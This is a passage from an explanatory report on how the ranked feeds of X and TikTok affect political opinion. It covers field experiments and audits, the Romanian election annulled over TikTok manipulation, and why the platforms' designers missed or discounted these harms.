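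Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* describes one remedy the team has built, a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values. Epstein acknowledges that such feeds could become echo chambers.

### Turning the ranking on

None of this shows that the ranked feed changes anyone's politics. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in an experiment in the summer of 2023, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They could run it without X's help because X let each user choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following").

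The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers asked each person which feed they normally used, then randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and answering a second survey, which 4,965 people completed. About 85 per cent said they had mostly or always used their assigned feed.

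This design contained two experiments. About three quarters of participants already used the ranked feed, and half of them had to turn it off. The rest used the chronological feed, and half of them had to turn the ranking on. The table gives the main results for the second, smaller group. The last column shows 95 per cent confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

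| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Turned ranking on | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen policy priorities that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 |
| Investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 |

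The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The third row means that people who turned the ranking on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. (The differences do not always match the rounded percentages exactly.)

All four intervals exclude zero, but they are wide because the results come from at most 1,206 of the 4,965 participants. The true effect on policy priorities could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The result for followed accounts comes from only 556 people, because many participants did not share their usernames.

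Gauthier and colleagues measured several outcomes, and one or two might have passed a statistical test by luck. They therefore combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which the ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). This effect is small for an individual, and about the size of the smallest effects that the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources could rule out. Across a whole country, it could matter in a close election if opinions about policy affected votes. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure votes, and they found no detectable effect of the ranking on party identification or affective polarisation.

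The change seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats' opinions hardly moved, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. On this evidence, the ranking made people who were open to conservative arguments somewhat more conservative, with little sign that it converted opponents.

### Turning it off

People who turned the ranking off did not become more liberal. The Republican share of their priorities rose by 0.9 points, and the other measures of opinion changed by a point or less, all small enough to be due to chance.

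A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another do not prove that the two effects differ. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a more direct test. If turning the ranking off simply reversed the effect of turning it on, the two changes in the combined index would add up to zero. In fact they add up to

0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141 standard deviations

with a margin of error of about 0.10. The asymmetry is therefore unlikely to be chance for opinions as a whole. For the single question about the investigations into Trump, the same calculation is inconclusive.

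Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people followed. To see how ranking changed what people saw, they asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both feeds, and several hundred did.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
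| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The ranked feed still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, unsurprisingly, since the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Ranking raised the conservative share more than the liberal share, but the largest political change was that it cut posts from news organisations by more than half. It also promoted activists on both sides.

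People who had turned the ranking on then began to follow some of the activists it showed them, and the increase in follows was entirely for conservative activists. These follows remain in place if the person turns the ranking off. For example, a person might follow accounts that publish 200 posts a day, none of them by activists. If the ranked feed leads the person to follow three activists who each post 20 times a day, activists will supply 60 of the 260 daily posts, or 23 per cent, when the person returns to the chronological feed.

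The data fit this explanation. The extension showed what participants would have seen in a chronological feed at the end of the experiment. In that feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for participants who had turned the ranking on than for those who had not (interval 2.6 to 15.5). Turning the ranking off barely changed which accounts people followed.

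The mechanism could also explain why removing the ranking from Facebook in 2020 had no detectable effect on opinions, because the participants kept the friends, pages and groups they had gathered while using the ranked feed. If earlier recommendations influenced whom people follow, a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, and comparing it with the ranked feed misses part of the recommender's effect. Milli and colleagues raise this problem about their own study.

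Differences between the users could also explain the results. People who used the chronological feed in 2023 had chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, people who want control over their feed may also react differently to what an algorithm shows them. Many of them had probably already used the ranked timeline at some point between 2016 and the experiment. A stronger test would be to turn the ranking on for some users, then off again, and check whether their opinions returned to where they had started.

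### Moving hostile posts up and down

Gauthier and colleagues could not change X's ranking. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did so without the company's permission. In a commentary on the experiment, Tucker and Allen note that such tests generally need the platform's cooperation, which researchers rarely get.

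When a participant opens X, a browser extension intercepts the ranked feed and sends it to the researchers' server. A large language model on the server identifies the political posts and checks each one for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expresses at least four of the eight counts as hostile. The server returns the reordered feed about three seconds later.

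The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and divided them between two experiments. Each lasted ten days, and the feeds stayed unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the software moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, so that this group saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised the treatment group's exposure by 23 per cent. A preprint of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives these details.

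Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of growing hostility between American parties. Both intervals nearly include zero, but the two experiments moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and questions placed inside the feed gave similar results. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for.

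The comparison with three years of history makes the effect sound more lasting than the evidence supports. Participants answered the last survey the day after the experiment ended. The changes had also affected how angry and sad people felt while reading, but those effects had disappeared by then. The effect on feelings towards the other party may have faded soon afterwards.

The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues changed affective polarisation and the one by Gauthier and colleagues did not, but they tested different things. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostility and removed nearly all of them, whereas turning X's ranking on or off changes many things at once, including the amount of entertainment in the feed. The result from Piccardi and colleagues establishes that a ranking can affect how people feel about the other party, which the Facebook experiments had left in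 doubt, but not that X's ranking had made its users more hostile than a chronological feed would have.

The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts in either experiment, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. X could perhaps demote such posts without losing much engagement, as Facebook did when it stopped counting the angry reaction. However, with a sample of this size, the researchers could have missed a fall in engagement of 1 or 2 per cent, which would matter to a large company.

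### Did Musk tilt the feed?

Huszár and colleagues measured an advantage for the right in 2020, when few people accused Twitter's managers of favouring conservatives. Elon Musk, who bought the platform in October 2022, has strong political views and the power to change its code. A political tilt in the feed might now be an unintended result of ranking by engagement, a deliberate choice, or both.

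*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* provides the best evidence on how ranking affected the reach of Musk's own account. It reanalyses the feeds that Milli and colleagues collected in February 2023, using 188 left-leaning participants and 188 similar right-leaning ones. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. The US president's account, which came second in both, appeared in the chronological feeds of 74 people and the ranked feeds of 68. The Associated Press, the New York Times and the BBC were among the accounts that lost the most reach in the ranked feeds, and several right-wing commentators were among those that gained the most.

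Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted also each reached about four more people per thousand in the ranked feed. Accounts that posted provocative material gained exposure too. After the researchers allowed for these factors and for whether an account was verified, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage, although left-leaning ones still lost exposure. The researchers conclude that the algorithm probably did not reward right-leaning accounts for their politics as such.

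That conclusion calls for caution because Musk's attention was itself politically skewed. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as chance would predict, and with 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half as many as chance would predict. If the owner's attention brings exposure and he gives it mostly to one side, the platform favours that side even though its code never refers to it. Adjusting for his attention removes this effect from the comparison. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since Musk may have replied to accounts because they were already doing well.

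An ordinary engagement-based ranking could have promoted Musk's account without special treatment. More participants followed his account than any other, and his posts drew huge numbers of reactions. The code Twitter published in March 2023 did contain labels marking whether a tweet was by Musk and whether its author was a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers think these labels were probably for testing. They show that engineers could track how changes affected Musk's posts, but not that his posts were given higher scores.

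Twitter made one deliberate change to who got exposure in this period by multiplying the scores of paying subscribers. The reanalysis, however, found no gain for subscribers compared with unverified accounts. A deliberate change to the formula can evidently have less visible effect than an accidental feature.

Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology and a colleague at Monash University found that engagement with Musk's posts rose suddenly around the time he endorsed Trump in July 2024, and that other conservative-leaning accounts gained too. They suggested that X might have changed its algorithm, TechYes (2024) reports. But Musk endorsed Trump on the day a gunman shot Trump at a rally, when interest in both men was bound to rise. Counts of likes and reposts can't show whether engagement rose because X changed the ranking or because the public was paying more attention.

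Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, used 120 automated accounts to record what X recommended around the election. Right-leaning accounts gained most from recommendations to people who did not follow them. Yet Musk was among the users most underrepresented in the feeds of left-leaning automated accounts, relative to the feeds of politically balanced ones. This comparison cannot rule out a special boost for Musk, because a boost applied to everyone's feed would also raise his exposure in the balanced feeds and so cancel out.

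In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the experts who assessed the 2023 experiment did not see it as proof of intent either. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thought the shift in opinions could be a by-product of competition for attention, since the most engaging political posts on X at the time were conservative. In a country where left-wing posts drew more engagement, the same system might push people to the left. This explanation fits the experiment's timing, a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and the fact that the right's advantage predated his ownership of the platform.

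Nobody can say whether that advantage grew after he took over, because the available figures are not comparable. Huszár and colleagues measured how many people legislators' tweets reached in seven countries, while Gauthier and colleagues measured the share of conservative posts in American feeds. The evidence for deliberate political favouritism is suggestive at best, and the old holdout group would have been the natural way to check. The published code cannot settle the question either, because it shows one version of the formula and not why anyone changed it.

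### The feed in late 2026

X has since replaced most of the system these researchers studied. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* quotes Musk as saying that the feed had been "purely AI" since November 2025. A model based on Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, now uses the posts each user recently engaged with to predict how that user will respond to each post. X still combines the predictions in a weighted sum, so people still decide how much each reaction counts. X also made the ranked feed the default for everyone, so more people are now in the position of those who turned the ranking on in 2023.

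MediaPost (2026) reported that in July 2026 X fixed a fault in the system that may have filled feeds with too many posts from accounts people did not follow. MediaPost thought the fault was a possible reason for the site's quarrelsome atmosphere.

The weights change every few weeks. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an outsider's reading of the code that X released in early December, puts a like at 0.708 points and a tap on "not interested" at −55.72, up from −43.2 in August. Since the software multiplies these numbers by predicted probabilities, a 1 per cent chance that a user will reject a post costs it

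0.01 × 55.72 = 0.557 points

which cancels out a 79 per cent chance of a like. This gives much more influence to what people say they don't want, although it does so only for posts that the user would personally reject. An enjoyable attack on the other side loses nothing.

Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, a post with such a label gets no points for the replies it is predicted to attract. One of the switches for this rule is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that X applies it. X has also written, but not turned on, a rule that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70 per cent if the post had an unusually high ratio of reposts to likes, which X calls a sign of "negativity".

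X has become warier of using replies to rank posts, but it is relying more on how long people look at them. In October 2026 Musk announced a model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post, and another that searches for posts people read to the end (Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*). He also posted a chart of rising time spent on X as a sign of success. YouTube made a similar choice in 2012 and later had to add surveys and quality ratings. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation. X has not disclosed how much weight the new models have, and no published experiment has tested their effect on users' politics.

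## TikTok, Romania's annulled election and the 2024 US campaign

The 2023 experiment on X suggested that a ranked feed can have lasting effects by changing whom people follow. Following matters much less on TikTok, a short-video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance. TikTok opens on a feed called "For You", which plays videos from accounts whether or not the user follows them, so a politician with few followers can quickly reach a large audience.

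In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most Romanians had barely heard of, won the first round of the presidential election after campaigning mainly on social media. The Constitutional Court annulled the election twelve days later. There is fairly good evidence that people manipulated TikTok and paid others to promote him there, but very little on how much the For You feed contributed. During the US presidential campaign that autumn, researchers measured a Republican skew in the feed's recommendations, but nobody has established what caused it.

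### The For You feed

In a 2020 post about the feed, TikTok wrote that its recommendations depend on how a user has responded to earlier videos, on video details such as captions, sounds and hashtags, and to a smaller extent on settings such as language and country. Watching a longer video to the end counts as a strong sign of interest. An account's follower count and the success of its earlier videos are not direct factors. An internal document that the New York Times obtained in 2021 gave a simplified scoring formula, a weighted sum like X's that included likes, comments and expected playing time.

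A YouTube viewer usually picks the next video from a list, whereas TikTok's software picks it for users, who can influence the choice only through their reactions to earlier videos. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, call this "indirect" agency. Users can also press a "not interested" button, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, has provisionally found that the system gives more weight to viewing time (Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*). Someone who watches a video to the end in disbelief and then asks for fewer like it might therefore get more of them. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works (Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of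 DSA*).

The system has to show a new video to some people before it can learn how others will respond. Suppose it tries a politician's video on 500 people and 25 of them like it, a rate of 5 per cent. If 50 fake accounts also watch the video and like it, the rate appears to be

(25 + 50) / (500 + 50) = 13.6 per cent

and the system may show the video to many more people. Once 50,000 real users have seen it and 2,500 have liked it, the same 50 fake accounts would raise the rate only from 5 to 5.1 per cent. The numbers are invented, and a real manipulator would also have to get past TikTok's checks for fake accounts. But fake engagement is clearly most useful early on, when the software knows little about a video. Later views come from real people whom the software chose, which makes it hard to say afterwards how much of a candidate's audience the manipulation produced.

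### From first place to annulment

Georgescu won 23 per cent of the vote on 24 November 2024. Hardly any reporters had followed his campaign, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Rumäniens Beinahe-Präsidenten drohen als Umstürzler 20 Jahre Haft*. In one video he bathed in an icy mountain lake and said that his faith and strong immune system would protect him from infections.

On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents about the campaign. The intelligence services described a TikTok operation that started shortly before the vote, used paid influencers and more than 25,000 "sleeper" accounts, and had Russian support. Two days later the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the election, partly because of the intelligence findings, as Albert (2024) reports in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*. The court also cited irregularities in campaign financing and ordered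 the whole election to start again, two days before the run-off was due. Moscow denied interfering, according to 24 Chasa's *Пращат на съд румънския бизнесмен, финансирал кампанията на Джорджеску в Tik Tok*.

Elena Lasconi, the liberal who would have faced Georgescu in the run-off, condemned the annulment, as did the US vice-president, JD Vance, who thought the intelligence services' suspicions were flimsy. The same court had confirmed the first-round result on 2 December, after a recount. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, published general guidance on such cases without judging the Romanian facts. It advised courts not to annul an election on classified intelligence alone, and to state exactly which violations they had found and on what evidence. It also noted that violations in online campaigns are particularly hard to prove.

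Romania reran the election in May 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from standing, and many of his supporters turned to George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR. Simion won the first round with 41 per cent but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, by about 54 per cent to 46.

### Fake accounts

Some of the best evidence of coordinated manipulation comes from TikTok, which can examine accounts in ways that outsiders can't. In an April 2025 report, the company said it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during 2024, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România*. It also reported that a network of 27,217 accounts had posted comments on a large scale to promote AUR and Georgescu. The accounts belonged to a business that sells fake likes, followers or comments (Romania Insider's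 *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026)).

The size of that network is close to the intelligence services' figure of more than 25,000, but they may not be the same accounts. Romania Insider dates the network to December 2024, after the first round. That may be when TikTok dealt with it, not when it began posting, but only activity before 24 November could have affected the vote that the court annulled. The use of a commercial provider also does not reveal who the customer was. TikTok's report is therefore good evidence that somebody tried to manipulate the service in Georgescu's favour, but much weaker evidence that Russia did. The number of accounts does not show how many real people saw their comments, or whether the comments led the system to recommend his videos more widely.

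### Undeclared money

Georgescu officially declared spending nothing on his campaign. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Bogdan Peșchir, whom they call a financier of the TikTok campaign, with bribing voters. Marica reports in *Romanian prosecutors indict alleged financier of Călin Georgescu's TikTok campaign* that the indictment lists 868 virtual gifts to 105 TikTok users and six transfers of cryptocurrency to two people. Viewers buy these gifts for livestreamers, who can exchange them for money. The alleged gifts were worth $289 each on average, or about $2,400 per recipient.

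Prosecutors allege that Peșchir recruited popular broadcasters, steered their discussions towards Georgescu and rewarded supporters during the broadcasts. Some users believed that he would send them gifts if they voted for Georgescu. Prosecutors also say that influencers received 390 lei, roughly 80 euros, for every 20,000 users. Peșchir is free while he awaits trial, and no court has ruled on the charges.

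Official estimates of how much he paid differ considerably. DCNews' *Bogdan Peșchir, trimis în judecată de Parchetul General* gives both the intelligence service's figure and TikTok's.

| Estimate by | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | More than €1 million in donations on TikTok | Not given |
| TikTok | $381,000 in payments | 24 October to 24 November 2024 |
| Prosecutors | $251,065 in gifts and $39,160 in cryptocurrency | 13 October to 27 November 2024 |

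The prosecutors' total is less than a third of the amount in the documents the court relied on. Different periods may explain part of the gap, and prosecutors presumably charged only the payments they thought they could prove were meant to buy votes.

Another payment doesn't fit well with the story of a Russian operation. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had found that the National Liberal Party, which was then in government and had its own candidate, paid for one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu. The campaign's messages described the qualities of a good president in general terms, and Georgescu's supporters attached his name to them. If that account is right, some of his paid promotion was accidental.

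Georgescu's own court cases will probably not clarify any of this, because neither concerns who organised or paid for the promotion on TikTok. He is on trial over an alleged plan to turn protests violent after the annulment (Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins*). In November 2026 prosecutors also sent him to trial for fraud, alleging that he and an associate induced a businessman to pay 1.1 million euros for a supposed bank guarantee (Veridica's *Călin Georgescu, trimis în judecată în dosarul de înșelăciune*).

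### Real support, and the recommender

The recount had confirmed that people really did vote for Georgescu, and the 2025 election suggests that demand for his politics was genuine. In November 2024 Georgescu and Simion together won about 37 per cent. In May 2025 Simion alone won 41 per cent, although the authorities and TikTok were by then watching for manipulation. TikTok had announced a team of 120 experts for the election. Anger about the annulment may have added to Simion's vote, so the second result is an imperfect guide to what voters had wanted six months earlier. Genuine support also does not rule out manipulation, since a person may sincerely back a candidate they would never have come across without paid influencers.

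The For You feed must have contributed something, because most people on TikTok find videos there and Georgescu began with a small audience. No public study appears to have measured how much, though TikTok has the data to do so. An investigator would need to know how many views of his videos came from the feed rather than from searches, followers or links on other sites, and then estimate how often the feed would have shown the videos without the fake engagement. If it would have recommended them nearly as widely, the fake engagement made little difference and the feed would have brought him a real audience without it. If the recommendations depended on the fake accounts, the fault lies more with TikTok's defences against manipulation.

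### The Commission's investigation

On 5 December 2024, the day before the annulment, the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data related to election risks, according to European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts*. On 17 December, it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. According to the announcement, which PubAffairs Bruxelles carried as *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, the Commission is investigating whether people could exploit the recommendation system through coordinated or automated accounts. It is also examining TikTok's policy on political advertisements and paid political content, and whether TikTok allowed for the regional and linguistic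 features of national elections, a question similar to the one about Burmese on Facebook.

TikTok prohibits political advertising, and it has defended itself mainly by listing what it removed. In the April 2025 report, it said it had removed more than 5,500 items of election-related content since the end of October 2024. A count of removals does not answer the Commission's question about the recommender. The advertising ban also does not stop supporters from paying broadcasters, because TikTok does not sell that promotion and may not know it is political.

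Romania was also slow to request a meeting with the large platforms. Slovakia, Luxembourg, Slovenia, Austria and Ireland all arranged such meetings through the European Commission before their 2024 elections. Lefterescu (2026), in *România a cerut târziu reuniune cu giganții IT, prin intermediul CE*, reports that Romania asked for one only on 26 November, two days after the first round. The meetings are voluntary, and it is unclear whether one would have exposed the campaign, much of which took place in the final weeks.

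In January 2026 two Romanian members of the European Parliament, Vlad Voiculescu and Dan Barna, complained that the Commission was "unacceptably slow", and that October its investigation was still open. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that every other election in Europe was now providing evidence for it, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*. The Commission can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* quotes Regnier as saying that the Commission wants election results to reflect citizens' choices, not a technology executive's preferences.

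A separate case about TikTok's design has moved faster, and news reports sometimes confuse the two. Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026) lists preliminary findings on researchers' access to data (October 2025), addictive design (February 2026) and the protection of minors (July 2026). The finding about the For You feed followed on 6 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image, not elections. But one remedy the Commission suggests, to stop using viewing time as a signal, would also change how the feed chooses political videos.

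### 323 experiments in the United States

Ibrahim and colleagues studied the feed directly during the 2024 US campaign and published their results in Nature as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026). Each week from the end of April to early November, they set up 21 new TikTok accounts on phones at New York University Abu Dhabi. They disguised the phones' locations so that TikTok would place them in New York (a Democratic state), Texas (a Republican state) or Georgia (a swing state). In each state, three accounts had Democratic interests and three had Republican ones. Three more accounts in Georgia had no political interests.

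On the first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported its party. For the next six days it watched whatever the For You feed played, pausing for an hour after every ten videos so that TikTok would not identify it as a bot. The researchers attempted 567 runs. TikTok blocked some accounts and others lost their internet connection, which left 323 runs that met the researchers' standards. In those runs, the accounts watched more than 280,000 recommended videos over 27 weeks.

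Three large language models then used the transcripts to classify, by majority vote, whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked. Only 26 per cent of the recommended videos had an English transcript, so the partisan results cover roughly 74,000 videos. The researchers found a similar partisan mix in a sample of videos without transcripts. The method still missed political messages conveyed only through images, tone of voice or another language.

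Accounts with Republican interests received about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than accounts with Democratic interests did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more content from the other side, most of which attacked Democrats rather than praising Republicans. Democratic accounts came across anti-Democratic videos 14.2 per cent of the time, while Republican accounts came across anti-Republican ones 5.8 per cent of the time, according to the researchers' account in Springer Nature Communities, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. Democratic accounts saw the other side's videos mainly on immigration, crime and foreign policy, while Republican accounts saw them mainly on abortion.

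### The adjustment for engagement

If Republican videos were simply more popular, a feed with no information about parties would still recommend them more often. The researchers therefore estimated how large a skew popularity alone would produce, defining it as

skew = Republican share of recommendations − Democratic share

In a hypothetical example, the two parties' supporters publish equal numbers of videos, but the Republican videos get 60 per cent of the likes. A feed that showed videos in proportion to their likes would be 60 per cent Republican and 40 per cent Democratic, a skew of 20 points. If accounts received 65 per cent Republican videos and 35 per cent Democratic ones, the skew would be 30 points, and the difference in likes would explain only 20 of them.

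Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of this kind, using likes, comments, shares, follower counts and similar figures. In every one, the observed skew was substantially larger than the model predicted. This is strong evidence that the skew didn't arise just because Republican videos got more likes or came from accounts with more followers.

The analysis does not rule out engagement altogether as an explanation, because the researchers had no data on how long people watched. TikTok's ranking seems to depend heavily on viewing time, and people can watch a video for a long time without tapping anything. If attacks on the Democrats kept people watching for longer, the feed could have favoured them, and the 48 models would have left the result unexplained. TikTok could check this in its own records.

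The skew may also come from the channels used to train the accounts. The researchers matched the two parties' channels for followers and likes, but the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones more often to officeholders. A recommender may be able to supply videos similar to a popular creator's more easily than videos similar to a senator's. In that case, part of the difference between the accounts would come from the kind of channel they had watched rather than its party.

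### Bots, intent and votes

TikTok objected that fake accounts do not behave like people. The objection is partly fair, because these accounts watched whatever the feed played, while a real Democrat who kept swiping past attacks on Kamala Harris would have signalled the system to show fewer of them. But both sets of accounts were equally passive, so passivity alone does not explain why the feed treated them differently.

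The researchers also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing videos favourable to their own side. This fits the audit, but people may misjudge what their feeds show them, and Republicans and Democrats may notice or remember different things.

The researchers who audited TikTok say they cannot tell whether the skew came from deliberate design, the system's response to the videos available, or both. Twitter's ranking had also favoured the right before Musk bought the company.

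The audit doesn't show an effect on votes either. It recorded one week of activity on new accounts run by bots, so it couldn't measure changes in people's opinions. Real viewers may have disbelieved the attacks, or become more eager to vote against the people who made them. Young Americans moved ten percentage points towards Donald Trump between 2020 and 2024, and many of them get news from TikTok, but they had many other reasons to change their minds. To estimate TikTok's share of that shift, researchers would need to assign real users to different feeds, as others did on Facebook and X.

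### Why attacks do well

The prominence of attacks fits other research on TikTok. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (2025) analysed 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently drew more engagement. Videos about immigration and election fraud were especially toxic and got a lot of attention. Research on Germany's 2025 federal election likewise found that political videos expressing negative emotions got more engagement. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) summarises this finding as the recommender rewarding divisiveness.

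Engagement figures alone don't establish that, because they also depend on how many people the system showed each video to. The same was true of the Facebook posts about political opponents.

### Drift on polarising topics

Pecher and colleagues tested whether the feed moves users towards polarising material over time. They ran 68 automated accounts that appeared to be in the United States, most in September 2025 and the rest in January 2026. The accounts were less passive than those in the 2024 audit. Each had an assigned interest, and a language model read every video's description and transcript. If the video matched the interest and the account's opinion, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise it skipped the video.

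The interests were US politics, vaccination, climate change, flat-earth belief and, for comparison, cooking. The feed adapted much more strongly to an interest in cooking than to any of the polarising topics except US politics. On vaccines and climate change, it tended to steer accounts towards neutral videos. On these subjects, the feed did not seem to lead accounts ever deeper into conspiracy theories, at least over the nine to fifteen days they used it.

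By contrast, the feed strongly reinforced an interest in US politics and gradually moved towards videos that opposed right-wing politics. The skew in 2024 was in the opposite direction, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the country may explain the change. The feed may favour attacks on whoever is in power, perhaps because people make and watch more videos against a government than for one. The Democrats held the presidency during the first audit and the Republicans during the second. Neither team tested this explanation, and the accounts behaved differently in the two audits, so the change may have another cause. Still, the later results are hard to reconcile with a fixed preference for Republicans in TikTok's software.

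## Why the designers missed or discounted the harms

Nobody has shown that any of these companies built its recommender to change people's politics, although suspicions about X under Elon Musk remain. The cases differ in who foresaw the harms and in how long the company took to respond.

| System | Benign aim | Quantity maximised | Early warning | What staff knew | Company response | Evidence of harm |
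|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations, 2012 to 2019 | Find videos people enjoy, discourage clickbait | Expected watch time | Guillaume Chaslot, by 2013 (his own later account) | Alt-right videos rivalled music and sport for engagement | Rejected a plan to stop recommending borderline videos, then adopted a similar one in 2019 | Good that the ranking spread borderline videos; weak that it radicalised many viewers |
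| Facebook News Feed | More contact between friends and family | Points for comments, reshares and reactions | An employee, soon after emoji reactions gained extra weight in 2017 | Angry and false posts did well; parties said they had become more negative | Partial fixes, mostly from 2020 | Good on which posts spread; mixed on parties; no detectable change in attitudes over three months |
| Facebook group suggestions | Help people find others with shared interests | Not public | Monica Lee, a Facebook sociologist, 2016 | Suggestions led to 64% of joins to extremist groups | Stopped suggesting political groups in late 2020 | Good that suggestions recruited members; none on members' views |
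| Facebook in Myanmar | Offer the same service in a new country | Predicted engagement | Local civil society groups, 2012 | Local groups kept reporting hate speech | Many more reviewers from 2018 | Strong that hatred spread on Facebook; weak on what the ranking added |
| Twitter/X timeline | Put the most relevant posts first | Predicted relevance, later a weighted sum of reactions | Twitter's own researchers, 2021 | The ranking favoured the mainstream right; later, that angry replies led to more ragebait | Published the research; changed the weight of replies in 2026 | Fairly good that it promotes hostile posts; one experiment found a small shift in opinions |
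| TikTok For You feed | Entertain people without their having to follow anyone | Predicted likes, comments and playing time | Romanian intelligence services, December 2024, after the vote | Not public | Removed fake accounts | Good that people manipulated the service; weak on what the feed added |

There may have been earlier warnings, especially about X and TikTok. Facebook's rows are the fullest because Frances Haugen leaked its documents, so simply counting ignored warnings would make Facebook look worse than companies that kept their documents private.

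### Who saw it coming

Some effects seem to have surprised everyone at the companies involved. Twitter's researchers could not explain why its ranking helped the mainstream right in six of seven countries. Facebook's engineers had been halving the scores of harmful posts for some time before a data scientist noticed that a few posts scored too high for halving to make a difference.

Outsiders predicted other harms. Civil society organizations in Myanmar began raising concerns with Facebook five years before the 2017 killings, and a newsletter editor warned in 2018 that giving Facebook groups more weight could backfire.

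The best-documented harms are those that employees reported and managers left alone or only partly fixed. YouTube stopped recommending borderline videos more than two years after Yonatan Zunger, who had proposed a similar change, left Google. Facebook stopped suggesting political groups about four years after Lee's presentation. In Myanmar, Facebook did not seriously increase its number of reviewers until six years after the first local complaints. A system's makers may be surprised by an effect at launch and still know about it for most of the time it lasts.

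### The retweet button

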